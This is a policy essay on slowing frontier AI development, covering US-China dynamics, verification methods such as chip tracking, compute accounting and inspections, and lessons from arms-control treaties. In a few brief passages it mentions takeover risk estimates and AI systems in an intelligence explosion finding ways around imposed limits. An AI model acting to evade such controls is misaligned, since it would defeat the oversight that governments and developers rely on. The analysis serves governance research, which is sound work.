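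The figure of 1% comes from an example in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to progress from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Lifland and colleagues suppose that this would carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover and that regulation could reduce it to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. But if the rules stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. The limit would have to fall as development slowed, or the risk added by the extra months would offset much of the benefit.

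Nobody can currently measure such risks to within one percentage point, and companies would press the assessors for favourable numbers. Lifland and colleagues also recognise that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are harder to abuse in this way, but they provide most of the extra time early on, when models are less capable. Lifland and colleagues think slowing down matters most later.

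They are confident that strict pacing should start by roughly the point when companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, but they all support trying moderate ones now so that officials can learn how to run them.

### Would slowing American laboratories slow China too?

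An American law would bind only American companies, so critics fear that it would let China take the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down as well, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American laboratories produced less, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

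Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. On their own, Chinese companies would therefore take about a year to make the progress that American companies made in four to eight months, which is between a third and two-thirds of the American pace.

Scher and colleagues' less optimistic estimate of about six months would mean that the nearest Chinese company hardly depends on American progress. With a six-month lead, the difference between the two estimates is important. If Chinese companies could manage only half the present American pace on their own, American laboratories could slow to half speed without losing their lead. If Chinese companies could keep up the full pace on their own, the same slowdown would eliminate the lead in a year. Neither estimate comes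 from an experiment, and only an actual slowdown would test them properly.

How much China slows also depends on what American companies keep selling. Chinese developers can keep distilling models that are already available, and they could get more outputs to copy under a rule that makes companies devote 70% of their computing power to customers. If American companies held back releases, Chinese developers would lose access to new models sooner than they would under a training limit, even if American research continued at full speed.

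The risk of theft strengthens the argument for slowing development. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, moving faster gives the United States little lasting advantage. Lifland and colleagues think slowing down while quickly improving security could even increase the American lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic's decision to delay training until it had better protected its weights follows this reasoning. Amodei would also keep restrictions on chip exports and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

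The claim is therefore plausible, but it supports a limited slowdown better than a long one. Lifland and colleagues themselves think the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, and they would let the country speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

### From American limits to an agreement with China

An agreement between the United States and China could delay superintelligence by years or even decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A in which decisions by the two countries delay it from 2030 to 2040. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast.

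Under Plan A, the two governments would prohibit the very rapid progress that automated AI research might produce. Several companies in different countries would reach similar levels of capability, so nobody would gain an overwhelming lead. Operators would publish the research done in data centres that train frontier models, including designs and training methods, but could keep work done in data centres that serve customers private. Publishing the research would make cheating easier to spot and reduce the reward for secret research. Lifland and colleagues think it would be less attractive for the United States to publish alone, because China would get American methods without giving anything in return.

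Like a halt, a long slowdown could create an overhang of computing power, which both countries could use to race if the agreement collapsed. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since signing it, for example through kill switches. That would make leaving the agreement much less tempting. But each government would have to let its main rival install or control a means of wrecking expensive data centres, and the rival might also use it in a dispute unrelated to AI.

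In *AI 2040*, the international agreement comes before any serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better for the United States to regulate first. China might adopt similar limits because it also wants AI to be safe, and the two countries could later write them into an agreement. Even if China did nothing at first, American officials would gain experience they could use in later negotiations. The United States could also tighten its limits if China introduced some, and relax them if China sped up development.

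The same four options could work internationally, but two rival governments would need more proof that the other was complying. They would have to agree on auditors, whereas the US government could appoint them itself under a domestic law. They might also need to convert existing chips so that they could only run models, not train them. Without such preparations, Lifland and colleagues warn, each country might have to begin by temporarily shutting down most of its AI chips, which would interrupt the services that pacing is supposed to preserve.

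## Could states check that others comply?

A government that agreed to a licence scheme, a halt or a slowdown would want to know whether its rivals were complying. It would have to find out where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and what researchers are working on. Each of these is harder to check than the one before.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey the available methods. Both were at MIRI, which wants a halt, but they say openly what doesn't work yet. They assume that the cheating party is a major state that holds the chips itself and has billions of dollars to spend on deceiving inspectors, so a device that would catch an ordinary smuggler may fall short of their standard. The table is based on their estimates, which are two years old.

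| Method | What it can show | What the inspected side gives away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, kept from the factory onwards | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Numbers, owners and sites | Under a year |
| Inspectors who visit and count chips | That declared chips are present | Access to the building | Under a year |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | 2 to 4 years |
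| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups aren't training one large model together | Access to cables and equipment, but no code | Mostly existing technology |
| Rerunning declared jobs elsewhere | That the chips did what the owner declared | Code and perhaps weights | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Sealed monitoring device beside each chip | Which operations the chip performs | Possibly only whether it obeyed the rules | 2 to 3 years, including fitting |
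| Satellites and spying | Large construction sites, some secret projects | Nothing by consent | Available now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything an employee knows | Whatever that person reveals | Available now |

### Where are the chips?

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips instead of searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and satellite photographs don't show which ones do. Analysts may not even be able to tell a data centre from a factory in these photographs, except perhaps by the cooling equipment. A search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but smaller sites matter too if developers can split a training run among them.

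New chips would be easier to track than those already in use. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it left the factory and follow it to its data centre. Nobody has kept a central list of the millions of AI chips already in use, so their owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would visit to check the serial numbers against the declarations.

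Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips but has secretly removed 100. An inspector who looks for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only ten are gone, the chance falls to about 26%, but ten chips are also much less useful to anyone cheating. Inspectors would need cameras and guarded exits to confirm that no chips left between visits.

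A chip can also help prove its location. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The method relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer instead. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a major state.

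The United States is already adopting weaker versions of these checks to stop smuggling. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. It covers more than 100,000 processors. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

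People dispute whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March that the bill's requirements were untested and might not be feasible. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

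The bill also leaves much to officials, who could choose location signals, sworn statements from companies, or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, sensibly objects that audits need to come at random or at very short notice, since a predictable visit gives a cheat time to prepare. The bill would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. The US government would also learn where exported chips were, but the Chinese government would learn nothing about chips in America, so a treaty would need more reciprocal checks.

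### What are the chips doing?

A large data centre is easier to detect than the training done inside it. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a sizeable town, and somebody has to deliver them and connect them to the grid. Training is hard to distinguish from inference because the same chips perform both, and both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. They usually differ in how much power they draw and how much data the chips exchange, but an owner who accepts a somewhat slower training run can make it look more like inference. Reinforcement learning blurs the difference further, because a model spends much of that training producing answers, which is inference.

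One approach is to account for the chips' time. The operator logs every job, inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, and the operator must then show that the unconfirmed hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40% utilisation, a run at MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to confirm more than 90% of the month's hours. Even if they confirmed 98% every month, the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden run after about five months.

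A higher limit is much easier to check. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a rough figure for today's frontier models, would take the whole site about four years. Inspectors could miss much of the site's work and still be sure that it hadn't trained such a model on its own.

Inspectors could check the log by repeating parts of the declared jobs in another data centre and comparing the results. In principle they would learn only whether the log was true. But the operator would have to send its code there, and perhaps its weights, which could be among a government's most valuable secrets. The United States and China would both need to be confident that the code and weights would not leak from that data centre. A less demanding option is to let an inspector read the code once, while measuring the power an approved job uses, and afterwards monitor only the power.

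Scher and Thiergart think that limiting the connections between chips may be one of the most effective methods if governments need something soon. An operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to the outside. Customers could still use a model running in a pod, because text takes up little space. At one megabyte a second, a pod could send out about 2,000 tokens a second for each chip. But to train one model across several pods, the pods would have to exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange would take about 39 hours at that speed, and a large training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

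This method also works better for a high limit than a low one. A pod of 128 H100s training on its own would need about 300 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴. The slow connections would hamper legitimate services that handle images or video, and researchers are developing training methods that exchange less data.

In the longer term, hardware could do more of the monitoring. Engineers could put a small processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record the chip's operations or control which other chips it works with. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. They think building equally secure functions into the AI chips might take three to five years.

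Such a device could also stop a chip from working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Foster plans to propose something similar in Congress next year. The difficulty in a treaty is that each government would have to be sure the other hadn't hidden a weakness in the device. The hardwired pause would avoid some of these problems by replacing the chips with ones that can't train frontier models.

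### Letting a rival into the laboratory

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments needn't wait for any of this technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside frontier laboratories in each other's countries, with permission to read internal messages, code and computing records. AI companies already keep extensive records of their experiments and their employees' work, so much of the monitoring system exists.

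Inspectors with this access could check whether companies follow rules that chip monitoring can't cover, such as limits on automated AI research or on which abilities a company may improve through post-training. This would be especially useful under an agreement to slow development.

Such inspections would let a rival learn nearly everything. The commentary replies that states can already steal most AI secrets through spies and hackers, so inspections would change less than people think. This argument holds better for some secrets than others, since a general idea for a training method leaks easily, but a working copy of the code is more useful and harder to get. The leading country would also give away more than the one behind it. Some AI companies have reportedly hesitated to give full access even to evaluators they invited, and they would presumably be more reluctant to give it to a Chinese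 official.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main challenges, along with the difficulty of proving a negative. To show that it isn't running a forbidden experiment, a laboratory would have to give inspectors extensive access.

An agreement might also require tests of what each side's models can do. Inspectors would need to know that the model they were testing was the one in use, and the developer would want to protect its weights. Some chips have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart think existing versions may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Even a perfectly secure test would have the usual weaknesses of capability tests.

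### Why research is hardest to check

Testing a new training method may take very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of them, developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents or, measured by total computing, about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much in under four days. Such an experiment is small enough to fall outside the chip rules in MIRI's draft treaty, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

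A secret research team would still face some obstacles. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so the team would eventually need more chips. Few people have the skills to advance the frontier, which makes it harder for a government to recruit many of them unnoticed. Most people would also obey a ban. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the estimate speculative.

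He lists 28 measures that might help, some of which aim to prevent violations rather than detect them. In known laboratories, software could scan the code and show inspectors only the parts that looked like forbidden research. It could also search people's requests to AI models. Both would protect secrets better than a human reader, but inspectors would need to know that the software had checked everything and that nobody had disguised forbidden work to get past it.

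Perhaps his most useful suggestion is to look for the results of secret research instead of the research itself. A team with a few hidden chips might discover a much better algorithm, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. Inspectors at large sites could therefore review training code for important methods that nobody had declared. This wouldn't catch a state that also had a large secret data centre. An unexplained improvement in a country's models would be another reason to investigate, but wouldn't prove a violation.

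Finding hidden projects is mainly a job for intelligence agencies and informers. Agencies can look for unusual hiring, chip rentals or researchers who stop publishing, and inspectors can interview people with the relevant skills. Scher also proposes paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. An American scheme for reporting financial offences pays informers 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money and asylum may be less persuasive in a country that watches its scientists closely and can punish those who stay behind.

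Automated research would make verification much harder. A covert project that uses AI systems in place of scientists has fewer people who might reveal it, and the systems can run on chips that inspectors don't know about. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. However, constant surveillance is easier to justify for machines than for people. Scher also warns that governments could turn their monitoring powers against political opponents or legitimate research.

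### Is AI too easy to hide?

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks checking compliance is a different kind of problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. Making a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large industrial plants, which inspectors can look for. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a company that makes DNA may notice a dangerous order, and a state might have to test a weapon or vaccinate its own people. Koonin thinks AI development is harder to detect than either. The knowledge is public, the work can be done in a bedroom or a bunker, and model weights are files that anyone can copy in seconds. From outside a data centre, an AI training run may look the same as a weather forecast.

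Koonin is right that ideas, small experiments and copied weights are hard to monitor, and Scher's evidence on research supports him. He is much less convincing about the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of specialised chips from a handful of factories. He says a credit card and a cloud account are enough for a determined developer, but the cloud company would notice anyone buying that much computing. The proposed treaties would let inspectors inside data centres, so it matters less that an outsider may mistake AI training for weather forecasting.

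Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether states would allow inspections. Koonin expects authoritarian governments to comply only when it suits them. This is a serious political objection, but it is separate from the claim that there would be nothing to inspect.

### How good is good enough?

Koonin acknowledges that Iraq, North Korea and Libya each evaded nuclear inspectors for a time, yet he considers the nuclear regime worth having. An AI agreement could also be useful even if states couldn't be certain that others were complying, as long as they could detect a large violation early enough to respond.

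How early a check must detect cheating depends on how quickly a cheat could gain a dangerous advantage. With today's methods, 10,000 hidden H100s would need about four years to match a frontier training run. A check with a 50% chance of finding them each year would have about a 6% chance of missing them for all four years. If better algorithms cut that time to six months, the same check would have about a 70% chance of missing them.

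Scher and Thiergart suggest trying to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take more than 25 years. Slowing down cheating can be valuable even if nobody detects it straight away. Weaker measures can still help in combination, particularly if they depend on different evidence. A state that fooled the cameras in a data centre might still have to explain missing factory records or an engineer who defected.

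Governments might also accept crude checks at first and improve them later. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that simple limits, such as slow connections between chips, might take a year to install and then hold for at least another year. Governments could use those two years to develop more secure hardware. The post makes an exception for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors and might find a way around the limits much sooner.

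If governments didn't trust any of the monitoring, they could still get high assurance through a crude fallback, which is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would protect secrets fairly well and be hard to fake at a known site, but businesses and hospitals would lose the services running on those chips.

### The closing window

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to use it. He assumes a regime like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, with rival states checking one another, and describes 15 developments that could defeat it. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse, and four reversible.

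Several of these changes are already under way. Smugglers and legitimate sellers are spreading chips to more places. Most computing power remains in large data centres, but Barnett is concerned with the absolute number of chips that nobody can find. If a constant 1% of all AI chips are missing, the danger grows as the world makes more chips. Companies are also publishing better ways to spread training across distant sites, and algorithms keep improving.

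The most abrupt change would come if a company trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or greatly help to build one that could, because monitoring training alone would then no longer be enough. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. The company also could not prove that it had deleted the model, because training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary computer drive.

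Barnett does not say when the window will close, and says there are no clear points of no return. He cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, it would take about two to seven years before a year's run on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation could match today's frontier. Nobody knows how much computing power a catastrophically dangerous model would take, so these figures are only illustrative.

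His conclusion also depends on how much assurance a government wants. He accepts that a system of liability or safety reports would need less comprehensive monitoring. A limit on only the very largest training runs is easier to check now than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and for the same reason it should remain checkable for longer.

Barnett recommends fairly modest steps in the meantime. Governments could require location checks on new chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware, keep the chip industry concentrated, and fund research on monitoring. Keeping the industry concentrated would be the hardest step to take jointly, because it means denying chipmaking equipment to other countries. The other steps would be useful even if governments never agreed to a halt, and they would take years to arrange, even in an emergency.

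Chinese and Western researchers have begun some of the preparation together. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that each could check, and how they could develop monitoring tools that both trust. IFP wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to prepare such measures. The talks have not got that far. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the two governments were discussing in November 2026 how to warn each other about AI incidents and share testing methods, and the emergency warning system they had discussed in September was not yet working.

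## What do earlier treaties on dangerous technologies show?

Governments have argued for over a century about whether to control the making of a dangerous technology or only its use. In July 1920, Britain asked the League of Nations what to do about poison gas. As Zanders recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), the League's military advisers replied that limiting production in peacetime would not prevent use in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. René Viviani, a French delegate, argued that preventing the use of gas required preventing its manufacture, which he thought even harder to control than gun manufacture.

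### A ban on use

The treaty that resulted, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, followed the advisers' view. It bans the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" but leaves states free to develop, make and store both. The United States had first proposed a ban on exporting gas. Other delegates objected that this would leave countries without a chemical industry at the mercy of those with one, and that Soviet Russia, which wasn't taking part, could ignore it. They also had no good way to tell chemicals meant for war from those meant for trade.

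The Protocol is a set of mutual promises, and many governments said when they joined that they would stop observing it towards any enemy who broke it. That gave them a reason to keep weapons ready. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Marshal Voroshilov announced in 1938 that the Soviet Union still adhered to the ban but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons on an aggressor's own soil.

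The Protocol provided for no inspections, and its record is mixed. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, though both had joined. The main armies in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of gas but did not use it on the battlefield, probably as much from fear of retaliation as from respect for the law. A ban on use can hold when each side can punish the other in kind, but such a ban is little help with a technology that may cause damage while still in the laboratory.

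### A ban on development, without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The treaty has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the treaty created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Council, could veto any investigation of itself.

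President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, Zilinskas writes, the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. It hid much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak, in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes.

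Outsiders had one good chance to discover the Soviet violation. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, some scientists doubted the charge, partly because the treaty allowed defensive research, so even proof of a laboratory leak wouldn't have proved a violation. A rule that banned research to make AI more capable but allowed research to make it safer would face the same difficulty.

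Defectors eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, its deputy director, followed in 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Alibek writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the programme had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the treaty, though officials under his successor, Vladimir Putin, again called it defensive. The relevant Soviet documents are still secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from former staff.

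The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for an AI agreement that relies on trust. The Soviet Union signed the ban on development, then expanded the banned work for almost two decades, even though thousands of employees could have revealed it. In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies have since made similar objections to outside evaluators.

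### Inspectors in the chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans both development and use, and provides for inspections. It also addresses the problem that the delegates could not solve in 1925. Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as making dyes or medicines, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

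Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague watch their destruction. The inspectors also visit commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. A member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, though the host may hide unrelated secrets before the inspectors enter. No government has ever used this power, perhaps because each fears being inspected in return.

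The treaty has worked very well for the weapons that states declared. Eight countries together declared about 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last of it in 2023. The treaty has done worse with small, hidden stocks. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the arsenal it had declared, but its forces later used sarin and chlorine. In 2018, months after inspectors certified that Russia had destroyed its declared weapons, somebody used a nerve agent of Soviet design in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it.

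An AI agreement might well produce a similar pattern, with good checks on large declared data centres but poor ones on hidden chips and small experiments. Whether that matters depends on the harm a small violation can do. A few kilograms of nerve agent can kill many people, but they don't change the balance of power.

### Limits on one step

Nuclear weapons states have never agreed to stop developing nuclear weapons. They have agreed to restrict testing, a step in development that weapons designers badly wanted and other countries could detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections each would accept. The two countries later exploded more than a thousand devices underground. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout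 but did much less to slow the arms race.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty not to test nuclear devices with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. This threshold is the closest precedent for a cap on training runs. Each side estimated the other's explosions from earthquake waves, but the same explosion produces stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others. For years American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because they had misjudged the geology. In 1988 scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The treaty came into force only in 1990. Disputes over how to count operations or utilisation could undermine a compute cap in the same way, and a joint experiment would be a sensible way to settle them beforehand.

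The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, and detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. No other country is known to have tested between 1999 and 2025. The established nuclear powers could do without tests because they had data from hundreds of past explosions and computers that could simulate new ones.

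### Five exemptions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricts the development of nuclear weapons for nearly all countries except those that already had them. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested a weapon before 1967 and could keep theirs in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members may not build nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they get help with civilian nuclear power. The five let the agency inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer.

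The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. Iraq's secret programme, discovered after its defeat in 1991, showed that inspectors who visited only declared sites could miss an undeclared one nearby, and many states have since accepted wider inspections. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because American security guarantees also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build them.

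In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence", and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that interest in any single global body had faded within a year. An agency that copied the IAEA's powers would also have a weakness, because it would inspect Brazil and South Korea thoroughly but the United States and China only where they invited it.

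### The plan to own the atom

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a far bolder plan, in which an international authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and carry out all the dangerous work itself. The committee had concluded that inspections alone could never provide security, because rival nations would be running the dangerous plants and inspectors would have to judge what each plant was really for. Under the proposal, inspectors would only need to check whether a country had such a plant, since having one would be a violation.

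Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added that punishment for violations must be certain and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would hand over its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union replied that all countries should first ban and destroy the weapons, and discuss control afterwards. At the end of December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan advanced no further.

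The order of the steps was one obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had the bomb and the knowledge to make more. American leaders didn't want to disarm before they could check on a secretive rival. Without its veto, the Soviet Union could also have been punished by a body in which the United States had more allies. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and many historians doubt that any version of the plan would have stopped him. His scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

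*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that President Truman was sure the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, and ignored Robert Oppenheimer's warnings that it soon would. A leader who expects to stay ahead indefinitely sees little reason to share. The paper concludes that states may accept shared limits on AI most readily while nobody knows who will win the race to develop it.

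### Three options for AI

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager use this history to ask what states could do about AI that might transform military power. They consider three kinds of agreement and mention a fourth outcome, in which one country dominates.

The option they find most feasible is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few leading states would keep advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, stop it from spreading, and share some of the benefits with everyone else. They would have to reveal little to each other, and cheating would matter less, because the tenth country to get a technology changes the balance of power far less than the first. But the scheme would make the world safe only if its members lost interest in taking risks. That happened to some extent with nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could destroy the other after absorbing an attack, an extra warhead was worth little,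 and they could agree to reduce their numbers. If each better AI system keeps bringing a large advantage, the members will keep racing.

They call the second option verifiable limits. States would restrict development and let others check that they comply, which covers most of the proposals for a halt or a slowdown. Emery-Xu and colleagues say such a regime must detect cheating early enough for others to stop it, and must not leave a compliant state worse off if the regime collapses. They also say a cap could leave many competitors just short of a dangerous system, each tempted to cheat, because it holds the leader back while others catch up. Some AI is also hard to declare. A hacking tool depends on secrecy, so disclosing it to inspectors makes it less useful, whereas a missile works just as well after it has been counted.

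The third option is an international monopoly, an idea derived from the 1946 plan. One body would control an input needed to build the most capable systems, most likely advanced chips. Countries could still write code and analyse data. As with uranium plants, any large training cluster outside the monopoly would be a violation regardless of its use, so inspectors would not need to examine the code.

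People often call a joint AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European centre for particle physics, which has no power to stop others from building accelerators. Without a ban on rivals, a joint AI laboratory would be one more competitor, which is a good reason to combine the laboratory with a ban, as Miotti and Wasil do. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a ban might be unnecessary if the United States, Europe and others pooled enough resources that nobody could hope to catch up. That looks doubtful, because rivals could presumably copy from a joint laboratory as Chinese companies have copied from American ones.

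A monopoly would also be frightening, because a state might capture the organisation or the organisation might seize power. Poorer countries would have good reason to distrust it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring digital keys from several governments to start a training run. A cruder idea is to put the data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons.

### Is there really no precedent?

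In support of their ranking, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When Britain gave up biological weapons, for example, its analysts thought these weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb.

The article tests the claim against the treaties on biological weapons, outer space and missile defence. It lists the chemical weapons treaty but does not discuss it. Its appendix, which it describes as a full list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, omits the 1963 and 1974 nuclear test bans. The table adds these and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

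| Treaty | What the leading powers gave up | What they still had | Foreign inspectors on their soil? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space | Underground tests | No |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | All biological weapons, on paper | Nuclear weapons | No |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Most defences against long-range missiles | The missiles themselves, to deter an attack | No |
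| Test threshold, 1974 | Tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller tests | Yes, from 1990 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | Yes |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Yes |

The claim holds, since the leading powers had something else to rely on in every row. But the last two rows contradict a related argument in the article, that great powers have been unwilling to accept invasive monitoring. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories for years. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. The article's own appendix describes the chemical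 weapons treaty's verification as intrusive.

The missile defence treaty is also a better precedent than Emery-Xu and colleagues allow, because it limited development as well as the deployment they mention. Article V banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. American officials explained in 1972 that "development" began with field tests, because the other side could see those, and that laboratory research was still allowed. The two superpowers thus drew a line partway through development, at the first step that satellites could check. The treaty lasted three decades, although the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret Article V. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it thought missile defence had become practical. For AI, the obvious place to draw such a line is at large training runs.

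A deeper problem with the claim is that almost any weapon has a substitute if one looks hard enough. A country with nuclear weapons can fall back on them in place of any other weapon. The claim therefore rests almost entirely on one case, the failure to stop the bomb in the 1940s, when the United States already had it and the Soviet Union soon would. That failure is a reason for pessimism about AI, but a weaker one than a pattern across a century of treaties would be.

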